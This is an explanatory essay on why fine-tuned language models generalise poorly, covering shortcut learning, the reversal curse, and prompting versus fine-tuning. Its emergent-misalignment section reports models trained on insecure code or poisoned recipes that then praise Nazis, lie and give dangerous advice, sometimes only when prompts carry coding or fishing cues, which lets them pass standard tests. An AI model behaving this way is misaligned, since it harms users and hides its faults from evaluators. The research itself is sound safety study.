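A model that uses only overlap scores 98% on this set and on new problems from the same source, but 50% on a balanced set, where all four cells are the same size.

Only 200 examples, or 2%, count against the shortcut. A model that guesses has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that follows overlap with 98% confidence has a loss of

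−0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02 = 0.098

The shortcut therefore achieves 86% of the largest possible reduction in loss. To remove the remaining loss, the model could learn what the sentences mean, memorise the 200 exceptions, or find a second shortcut that covers many of them. If annotators had mislabelled 2% of the problems, the table would look the same, and ignoring the exceptions would be right.

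### How HANS exposed the overlap shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found a similar imbalance in MNLI, a widely used NLI collection with 392,702 training examples. Among the examples whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these 133 with a second shortcut about negation and still predict entailment for other examples where the premise contains all the hypothesis's words.

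To test for the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 problems generated from templates. Relying on word overlap gives the right answer in only half of them. "The doctor saw the lawyer", for example, does not entail "The lawyer saw the doctor", though the words are the same. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 0% on swaps of this kind. BERT and three older models were nearly always right where the shortcut worked, but in most cases scored below 10% where it failed.

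McCoy and colleagues doubted that fine-tuning had damaged BERT's features, because earlier work had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, and MNLI is tiny compared with the pretraining data. They inferred that BERT probably had the information, but that MNLI did not make clear how to use it. They did not examine the features after fine-tuning.

Adding 30,000 examples built like HANS to the training data largely fixed BERT's errors on HANS without lowering its MNLI score. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT got all the subject-object swaps right without having trained on any. But its score dropped from 100% to 0% on passives where the answer was "entailment", such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still included passives where the answer was "no entailment",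 so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of giving that answer for every passive.

Researchers still use HANS to test remedies. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts automatically and then trains BERT with a product of experts. This method multiplies the model's probabilities by those of a second model that uses only the shortcuts, and trains the product to fit the labels. In the invented set, the shortcut model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 on ordinary examples and 0.02 on exceptions. If the main model starts undecided, each example pulls on it with a strength of one minus the shortcut model's probability for the right answer. The 9,800 ordinary examples then pull with a total strength of 9,800 × 0.02 = 196, the same as the 200 exceptions (200 × 0.98 = 196).

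With this method, BERT's accuracy on overlap problems without entailment rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, while its MNLI score fell by about one point. With ordinary training, the reported spread in scores was 0.19 points on MNLI and 9.78 points on the overlap problems. This fits the prediction that models can look identical on in-distribution data and differ on out-of-distribution data.

The hotel firm could check for this without labelling any tweets. It could fine-tune several copies of its model with different random seeds and compare their answers on the tweets. If the copies agree on reviews but often disagree on tweets, the reviews do not determine how to classify tweets. Agreement on tweets would be less informative, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut, as the four models tested on HANS did.

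### A phishing filter that trusted a professional tone

More recent models also learn rules that their developers did not intend. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (*Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 12-billion-weight Mistral model to label emails "SPAM" or "LEGIT". They trained one copy of each model on the Enron collection, about 33,700 emails from the early 2000s, many in formal office language, and another on a mixture of Enron, the more varied SpamAssassin collection and a set of phishing emails from around 2020. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed spam and false alarms into one number, with 1 being perfect.

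| Model | Enron, before training | Enron, after training on Enron | Mixture, before training | Mixture, after training on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Gemma gained 0.41 from the mixture and Llama only 0.08, although both trained on the same emails. The result therefore depended on the base model as well as the data. All three models were trained with the same settings, so Llama might have done better with different ones.

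Each model was tested on new emails from the collections it had trained on, so these scores do not measure OOD performance. The evidence of a shortcut comes from individual errors. Bobe and colleagues analysed the best model, the Gemma copy trained on the mixture, with SHAP, which estimates each word's effect on the answer by averaging it over many subsets of the other words. On a newsletter that counted as spam, "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the model towards "LEGIT" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR", which pushed it towards "SPAM". They concluded that Gemma had learned to treat a formal, professional style as a sign that an email was legitimate. A phishing email written in that style could get through. They inspected only a few such cases by hand, so it is unclear how many of the model's errors come from this rule.

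Wrong labels may have made the problem worse. The test data included a "Nigerian prince" letter labelled as legitimate. Bobe and colleagues used Gemma to look for more such errors, and its answers contradicted 18% of the labels across the three collections with high confidence. This is a doubtful estimate of the error rate, since the same model's answers matched 91% of the labels in the mixed test set. But even a modest number of wrong labels makes real exceptions harder to tell from mistakes.

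### Perfect at two steps and lost at one or three

The phishing experiment cannot show exactly which rules fitted its data, because a style of email is hard to define. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used artificial problems, for which those rules can be identified exactly. Each problem is a string of letters and a list of operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and another moves the first letter to the end. In that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. The model has to write out each step and the final answer.

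Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on problems with two operations. Both models got 100% of new two-operation problems exactly right. Both scored 0% on problems with one operation, and on problems with three operations LLaMA scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%. The rules "carry out every operation on the list" and "always carry out two operations" give the same answers on all the training problems, so nothing in the data favoured the rule the researchers had in mind.

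Smaller models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch made similar errors. Models trained only on strings of four letters added or removed letters when given strings of other lengths. Models trained on one order of the two operations got 100% of final answers right when the order was reversed, but got none of the intermediate steps right. They had kept to the old order, and the two operations give the same result in either order. Checking only the final answers would have missed this error. In the reversal curse, a related failure, a model trained on "A is B" cannot supply A when asked about B.

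Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error. If a single error costs at most B, then with high probability

average test error ≤ average training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where Δ measures how far apart the training and test distributions are, from 0 to 1. Two-step and three-step problems never coincide, so Δ = 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B anyway, so the bound allows the failure but does not predict it.

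The title suggests that chain-of-thought reasoning is an illusion in general, but these results cannot establish that. Exact-match scoring also gives no credit for a nearly correct chain. The experiments do show that a model can write fluent, correct reasoning on every problem like its training data without learning the general procedure. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of an unseen operation, about 15 in every 100,000, the models trained from scratch quickly learned it.

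### When training under one label drives the score under another to zero

In the earlier cases, a model failed to extend what it had learned. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that gets worse on some questions as it improves on others, although the questions are identical. A policy here is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy responds differently to different kinds of prompt.

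One experiment used easy multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with answers written for two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name, as in "I am Alice". The 375 questions, two labels and two characters gave 1,500 examples. After supervised fine-tuning on all of them, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, began as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, under either label.

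Barzdukas and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with RL on only the questions with label A. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the name. The model's accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%. Under label B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now nearly always answered as Alice, who refuses those questions. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob and had the opposite effect on accuracy.

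A simple model shows why. Let wᵢ be the probability of using policy i and rᵢ its average reward on the training prompts. Keep the policies fixed, so that training can change only their probabilities. The average reward is

r̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

Each wᵢ depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, through wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ). Training moves the scores in the direction that raises r̄ fastest:

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

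A policy's score therefore rises if its average reward is above r̄ and falls if it is below. Under label A, Bob always refuses, so his reward is zero. The log odds of Alice over Bob then grow at the rate 2 · w_Alice · w_Bob · r_Alice. This rate is positive as long as both policies remain in use, so Alice's probability approaches 1.

Suppose each character is right 60% of the time when it answers. Before RL fine-tuning, the model scores 0.5 × 60 = 30% under either label. Afterwards it scores 60% under A and 0% under B, without learning any science. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the score under A double from 30% to 60% in preliminary runs that sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities. Their main results used the most probable word at each step, which exaggerates small differences between the two starting probabilities. Gemma had scored 65.1% before any of this training, so RL fine-tuning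 roughly restored an ability it already had.

A real network could also improve the policies themselves, for example by teaching Bob to answer under label A. But half of the model's sampled answers already began as Alice, so making that opening more likely was probably an easier way to raise the reward. Training could not teach Alice to answer under label B, because no prompt had that label.

A third character, Carol, answers correctly under both labels. Under label A she scores the same as Alice, so the reward does not distinguish Carol, the policy the developer wants, from Alice, who fails under B. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two policies share the highest reward, the one that starts with the higher probability increases its lead. The outcome then depends on which policy was more probable before RL fine-tuning.

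The effect also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and when two different question collections replaced the two labels. In a version with years as labels, the model first learned policies that stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. RL fine-tuning on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions raised the score for each year in turn, but the score for 2027 stayed at zero. The 2027 score could not have risen if training only chose among existing policies, because none of them answered 2027 questions.

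The researchers planted these policies, so the experiments do not show how often ordinary models contain anything similar. But they show that a model's score can fall without the model losing the ability being tested, and that its reward can rise while its behaviour gets worse on prompts left out of the training.

### Generalising too widely

A model can also learn a rule that is too broad. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Betley led in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when a user asked for programming help, without telling the user it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

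The training data fit both "write insecure code" and the broader rule "harm the user", and the model's behaviour elsewhere matched the broader rule. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control experiments that support this reading. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, nor did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Nearly the same code therefore had different effects depending on the intention it suggested.

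Later experiments found the effect with other data and larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%.

Researchers disagree about why models learn the broader rule. *Follow the Gradient* summarises one account, in which the broader rule reaches a lower loss, is more stable and has more influence on text like the pretraining data than a rule confined to the narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence that the broad behaviour was already available in the base model. It identifies a few directions in the model's internal activations, present before fine-tuning, that it associates with a harmful character. Removing these directions from the activations during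 fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no such fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. These results suggest that fine-tuning made an existing feature more active instead of damaging it.

This explanation may be incomplete. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing accounts rest on different data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. The resulting behaviour also varies with the training data, as models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

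If the data are ambiguous, gentler training should help little, and Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested several forms of it. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often each gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. They converted each rate p to Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. The two rates then lay close to a straight line:

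Φ⁻¹(p_OOD) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_ID)

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along its line. When a model gave less unsafe advice on other subjects, it was mainly because it had learned less of the behaviour on the training subject. For Qwen2.5-14B, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA changed the slope β by at most 0.13. These results support the view that the ambiguity is in the data.

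The choice of layers made a larger difference. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. From medical advice to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the earliest three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If the unsafe rate on medicine rises from 50% to 84% and the rate on home repairs starts at 16%, a slope of 0.63 would raise the home-repairs rate to about 36%, and a slope of 0.37 would raise it to about 26%. Choosing which layers to train can therefore limit how far an unsafe rule spreads, without new data. However, a habit of flattering the user spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

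### Why more varied data is only part of the cure

Collecting examples that remove the ambiguity in the training data often works. BERT improved greatly on HANS after training on similar examples, and the code models of Hajipour and colleagues recovered much of their lost performance when the training set included half of the missing programs. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that purely narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. Varying the wording of the instructions may also help SFT.

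Suppose the developer raises the share of exceptions in the invented NLI set from 2% to 20%. The lowest loss the model can reach using overlap alone rises from 0.098 to 0.500, so the shortcut achieves 28% of the possible reduction in loss instead of 86%. Learning another rule can then reduce the loss much further. But the developer has to know that overlap is the problem before choosing which examples to add.

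Varied training helped Llama only a little, raising its score on the mixture from 0.59 to 0.66. Bobe and colleagues present Llama as a warning that variety can backfire, but they compare that 0.66 with the 0.78 it scored after narrow training, on a different test set. Gemma's mistake on the newsletter is better evidence that variety does not fully solve the problem, since that copy had trained on all three collections.

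More varied training data can also replace one unwanted rule with another that is harder to detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the training data. The helpful conversations had ruled out the rule "be harmful everywhere", but "be harmful when the prompt resembles a coding task" still fitted all the examples.

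Training on helpful conversations afterwards had the same weakness. Even after 10,000 of them, models previously trained on insecure code could pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data from the original experiment also gave misaligned answers when prompts contained cues from that data, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes, so the control was not as free of misalignment as it had seemed.

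Making the harmless examples look more like the harmful ones did not remove the problem either. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The rates were much lower than with insecure code, but a test that didn't mention fish or the sea would have missed the problem.

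No finite training set can rule out every alternative rule. If texts differ in 20 yes-or-no properties, they have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and 10,000 examples can cover at most 1% of them. A model can still handle combinations it has not seen if it already favours a sensible rule, as BERT did when it handled swaps missing from its training data. That success depended on BERT's inductive bias as well as on the examples.

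The hotel firm would probably gain more from a hundred reviews chosen because plausible rules give them different labels, such as short complaints and long, enthusiastic reviews, than from another thousand typical ones. It should keep some of the chosen reviews out of training, then test the model separately on those and on labelled tweets. If the model improves on the held-out reviews but not on the tweets, length was not the main problem, and the firm has to look for another difference between reviews and tweets.

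## The view that a task is better taught in the prompt than in the weights

The hotel firm could prompt its base model, which scored 78% on tweets, compared with 70% after fine-tuning on reviews. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it cannot damage pretrained features or erase other skills. The firm can also state the rule it wants, and one sentence telling the model to judge the guest's opinion and ignore the text's length can rule out the length shortcut. If the mix of texts changes, the firm can rewrite the prompt the same day.

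Prompting works only if the base model can already do the task or learn it from the prompt. Supporters of prompting also claim that a model can use a new fact in more ways when the fact is in its prompt than when the model learned it by fine-tuning.

### How a model uses its prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which information passes between words through a mechanism called attention. For the word it is processing, the network computes a query vector q. For each word i in view it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then adds up the values,

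Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

so that words whose keys match the query count most (the formula leaves out a scaling constant). The query depends on the question, which means that one sentence in the prompt can serve several questions. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, use the example "Plato taught Aristotle". With that sentence in view, a model can answer both "Who did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?" Later layers apply attention again to the results of earlier ones, so the model can also combine several facts.

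Fine-tuning on "Plato taught Aristotle" happens before anyone asks a question. It makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught", but the loss does not reward the model for recalling Plato when given Aristotle.

How a model gets from a few worked examples to a new answer is less well understood. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, describe several partial explanations. Some researchers point to induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Others treat the prompt C as evidence about which task t the user has in mind:

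p(y | x, C) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) · p(t | C)

Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of judging reviews by opinion rather than by length. A long, unhappy review labelled "negative" fits both rules, so the odds don't change. A short complaint labelled "negative" fits only the opinion rule. If each rule allows 5% exceptions, that example multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, raising them to 171 to 1. On this explanation, a few examples are enough because pretraining has already narrowed the choice of rules.

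A third group of researchers argues that the network, with its weights fixed, does something like gradient descent on the examples in the prompt during a single forward pass. The evidence comes mostly from simplified regression problems, and Dong and colleagues think the mechanism is still unclear.

### What an instruction supplies and what examples add

An instruction names the task and perhaps the permitted answers, and the model has to rely on pretraining for the rest. Examples can show what the inputs look like, what format the answer should take and what a label means. They can also contain information the model doesn't have. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) distinguishes the examples from the template, which consists of the layout of each input, the word that stands for each label and any instruction. The same examples can work better in one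 template than in another.

The labels on the examples in a prompt sometimes matter very little. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores only slightly. With the right format, keeping only the inputs or only the set of labels preserved up to 95% of the gain from examples. The models had apparently used the examples to recognise a task they could already do.

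In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated this task recognition from task learning on 16 classification datasets. To measure recognition, they labelled the examples at random. To measure learning, they removed the instruction and used numbers as labels, randomly reassigning the numbers to answers for each prompt, so that the model could learn what "0" meant only from the examples.

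With random labels and eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million weights) scored about 10 points above chance. Larger models and longer prompts hardly improved on that. With numbers as labels, small models gained nothing from more examples, but the largest GPT-3 model, given 16 examples, scored as well as it did with ordinary labels. Progress was slower on natural language inference than on sentiment. All these models are now old, and task learning may appear at different sizes in current ones.

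The distinction still matters to the hotel firm. If it wants ordinary sentiment labels, the model may only need to recognize the task and draw on what it learned about tweets in pretraining. If the firm has its own definition of a complaint, under which a late refund counts but a question about refunds doesn't, the model has to get that definition from the prompt or from training.

### The reversal curse

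In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a fine-tuned model could use some facts in only one direction. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the name and description in the same order. The model learned to describe Daphne Barrington but could not name her when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time".

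| Order in the training sentences | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These are results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights. The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Where the model scored zero, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes, other training settings and a larger dataset, and they added other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. None of these changes helped, but models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

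"The Reversal Curse" offers a tentative explanation based on the loss. Training on "A is B" lowers −log p(B | A), but the loss doesn't include −log p(A | B). An update may therefore change the model's representation of Daphne Barrington to include her film without linking its representation of the film to her.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that performance on reversal tests depends on the training objective. GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%, and a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. The failure therefore comes partly from training models to predict the next word, which is also how developers pretrain most of them. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that even trillions of words of pretraining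 text do not remove the failure, because so many facts are rare. They train on every text twice, the second time in reverse order with names kept intact.

"A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand for a statement and its reversal. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal needs the inverse relation as well as the swapped names. "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle was a pupil of Plato, but it does not support "Aristotle taught Plato". A model that learned to swap names freely would make the mistake BERT made on the HANS example about the doctor and the lawyer.

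### The same documents in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund and colleagues tested prompting only briefly. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how prompting compares with fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues either put a set of documents in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, or fine-tuned the model on them. The prompts contained statements of fact more often than worked examples of a task, so "in-context learning" here means more than few-shot prompting.

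The facts had to be new to the model, or pretraining could have supplied the answers. Lampinen and colleagues reused the invented celebrities and built other datasets out of nonsense words. For the largest, they took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced every noun, verb and adjective, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". They spread the facts over 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. They scored answers by comparing the probability the model gave to the right statement with the probabilities it gave to several wrong ones. In the largest dataset, they chose wrong answers that were right for other entities, so the model could not succeed by picking whatever sounded familiar.

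On the celebrity reversals, the prompted model was nearly always right, while the fine-tuned model was nearly always wrong. Each question had four possible names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always picked names that had followed a description somewhere in training, and the correct names never had. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as its failure to link descriptions to names.

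Prompting had a smaller advantage on isolated nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", perhaps partly because of the nonsense words. The prompted model's score on the original reversals also dropped when Lampinen and colleagues gave the celebrities nonsense names. On simple syllogisms ("All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", so "All troff are yomp"), fine-tuning beat chance and prompting did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the right conclusion by word association for some kinds of syllogism.

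The largest dataset allowed several kinds of test on one connected body of facts. The examples below use the real words in place of the nonsense ones.

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | From "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird" | Prompting clearly better; fine-tuning above chance |
| Syllogism | From "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" to "dogs are warm-blooded" | Prompting clearly better |
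| Held-out category | The documents state only which larger category eagles belong to; the questions cover everything that follows from it | Hard for both; prompting barely helped |

Fine-tuned models did better on these reversals than on the celebrities, probably because other sentences in the training data helped. If the articles also state that eagles have wings, the model can connect eagles with birds without reversing anything. *Latent learning* supports this explanation with small models trained from scratch on similar data. These models handled reversals fairly well when such associations pointed to the answer, and worse when the wrong answers shared those associations because they came from the same branch of the hierarchy. A firm that fine-tunes on a manual that repeats each fact in several contexts may therefore lose less than the celebrity test suggests.

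The case for prompting is weakest on the held-out categories, where the model had the necessary facts in its prompt but still drew few of the conclusions. Model size also mattered. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning, in four steps:

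1. Prompt a language model with one training sentence at a time and ask for rephrasings and reversals. From "trillips are taller than zax" it can produce "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. Put the whole training set in the prompt, pick out one document, and ask for everything that follows from it in combination with the rest.
3. Add all this text to the original data and split the documents into separate sentences.
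4. Fine-tune on the enlarged set, then test the model without any documents in its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that splitting helps because a sentence is easy to predict right after a paraphrase of it. If the paraphrase raises a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.90, the training signal from that word (one minus the probability) falls from 0.99 to 0.10, and the model learns little from the second version. This explanation fits their finding that splitting consistently helped with the enlarged data but sometimes did harm with the original documents, which contained less repetition.

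Fine-tuning on the enlarged training set matched prompting on the celebrity reversals and beat it on many of the other tests. It even improved answers to questions that only rephrased a training sentence, and it worked with the smaller model too. The added text contained no outside facts, only consequences that the model had worked out with the documents in its context, so fine-tuning only had to store them.

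Weights can therefore store a fact in both directions, and ordinary fine-tuning fails partly because of what the training text states explicitly. This makes the view similar to the argument about ambiguous data. If the training sentences always go from name to description, they don't show the model how to answer a question that starts from the description.

The remedy requires someone to guess in advance which consequences will matter, a weakness that *Latent learning* describes. In one of its experiments, small models learned codebooks that each gave a code symbol for each of 40 inputs. The models could recite a codebook and encode new messages with it. But they failed on entries that had appeared in the codebook and never in an encoding exercise, unless the codebook was in the prompt. Developers could write the missing exercises, but only for uses they had thought of.

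Retrieval avoids the guess by keeping the documents in a store, from which a search program puts the relevant ones in the prompt when a question arrives. With a perfect search program, which always included a relevant document among some irrelevant ones, the same small models did very well on the unused codebook entries and on held-out reversals. But when no training document showed a fact in both orders, they scored only about 12% on reversals, even with retrieval. A model therefore has to learn how to use its prompt. Real search programs also miss some relevant documents.

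### Later results with a model that reasons before it answers

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) revisited the question in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out a long chain of thought. They fine-tuned it on two separate invented worlds of 7,140 documents each and added inferences to the training data for only one. On the world without added inferences, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The method had put particular conclusions into the weights without making the model better at drawing conclusions from what it had learned. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that even the gain on strict reversals in the world with added inferences arose because the added text contained the test questions.

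They also fine-tuned the model with RL to recall relevant facts in its chain of thought before answering. Once the model has written a fact down, attention can combine it with others as if the user had supplied it. This improved answers in both worlds, including the one with no questions in the RL training. On syllogisms in the first world, the model did about as well as it did with all the documents in its prompt.

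Strict reversals, where no other fact leads to the answer, remained difficult. Asked which celebrity had swum with the Kraken as a free-diver, the model listed names it remembered, recalled each person's description and looked for a match. It was always recalling in the trained direction, from name to description. This method fails if the model doesn't list the right name or misremembers a description. It scored well above ordinary fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts at each question, but well below prompting.

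### Length, cost and the difference between facts and skills

A prompt has a maximum length, and a model may use a long one badly. Lampinen and colleagues found that documents interfered with one another as the prompt grew, so for the largest datasets they included only one in eight documents in the prompt. The facts overlapped enough for this to work, but the prompted model had less text than the fine-tuned one. Dong and colleagues cite cases where adding worked examples lowered performance, and others where the choice or order of examples changed it.

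Prompting also adds computation to every query. If the hotel firm put 2,000 reviews of 100 word-pieces each in its prompt and classified 10,000 texts a day, the model would process 2 billion word-pieces of examples daily. Fine-tuning for three passes over the same reviews would process 600,000 in total, and only once. Using 20 reviews in the prompt would reduce the daily total to 20 million, and saving the processed prompt between queries removes some of the repeated work.

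Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested knowledge of facts, whereas classifying reviews is a skill. Their one preliminary test of a skill used an invented rule for transforming mathematical formulas. Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more hardly changed prompting's score, while fine-tuning kept improving.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model can learn a skill by training on a description of it. They trained models on the Python code of short programs without showing the programs' output for any input. The models could often carry out these programs, but only if they had also trained on other programs that came with worked examples. For Qwen3-14B, one piece of code in the training data was as effective as up to 100 worked examples. The models still followed the code more reliably when it was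 in the prompt than when they had only trained on it.

For the hotel firm, these results apply most strongly where the model needs facts that pretraining didn't supply, such as the firm's refund rules. Sorting praise from complaints doesn't require reversing facts, and the base model can already do it fairly well. To find out whether 20 labelled reviews would help more in the prompt or in the weights, researchers would need to compare the two methods on an ordinary task, using the same model and the same examples.

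## The view that stronger pretrained models make the problem fade

The hotel firm's base model classifies 78% of tweets correctly when given only an instruction. A later base model might reach 90%, because developers keep pretraining models on more text and more kinds of text. On this view, distribution shift matters less with each generation of models, however developers teach the task.

On this view, little is new to a model pretrained on a large part of the web. The hotel firm's base model was probably trained on tweets, slang, sarcasm and text about hotels. If it can already judge a writer's opinion in all of these, fine-tuning on the reviews doesn't have to teach it that skill. The reviews only have to show which of its skills the firm wants and which words it should answer with. That should take only a small change to the weights, which is less likely to damage what the model learned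 in pretraining.

Broad pretraining could also help when the training data are ambiguous. If the reviews fit the opinion rule and the length rule equally well, they leave the odds between the two rules as they were after pretraining, just as examples in a prompt would. A weak model might start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the opinion rule, and a strong one with 999 to 1. But suppose each rule allows 5% exceptions and the firm has mislabelled a few reviews in a way that fits only the length rule. Each of those reviews divides the odds by 19 (95% ÷ 5%). One is enough to overturn odds of 9 to 1, and three overturn 999 to 1, because 19³ = 6,859. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but a better base model should still help most when the examples fit both rules equally well, and less when they favour the wrong one.

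People who say that stronger models solve the problem may mean that larger models have smaller OOD gaps, that they forget less during fine-tuning, or that they were pretrained on the test data. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a model that has memorised a set of test tweets may still fail on next month's tweets.

### From older networks to pretrained transformers

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) supports this view. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training each model on one source of text and testing it on another. When rating how similar two sentences are, an LSTM, a type of network common before transformers, scored more than 35% lower on a new kind of text, while RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, scored slightly higher. On natural language inference (NLI), BERT trained on telephone conversations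 scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

Size did not explain the improvement. Larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a related model, had gaps as large as the smaller versions. RoBERTa did better than the large version of BERT, and one of the main differences is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data. But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, was trained on roughly 840 billion words and word-pieces, compared with about 3 billion for BERT, yet the models built on it were less robust. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the pretraining text and the training objective both contribute.

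They also tested whether film-review classifiers become less confident on text of a completely different kind. They set each model's confidence threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, then counted the film reviews it wrongly flagged. When the unfamiliar texts were online newsgroup posts, models without pretraining flagged nearly all the reviews. Pretrained transformers always beat chance but still confused many texts. The hotel firm could use such a threshold to send unfamiliar messages to its base model, but the threshold would miss some.

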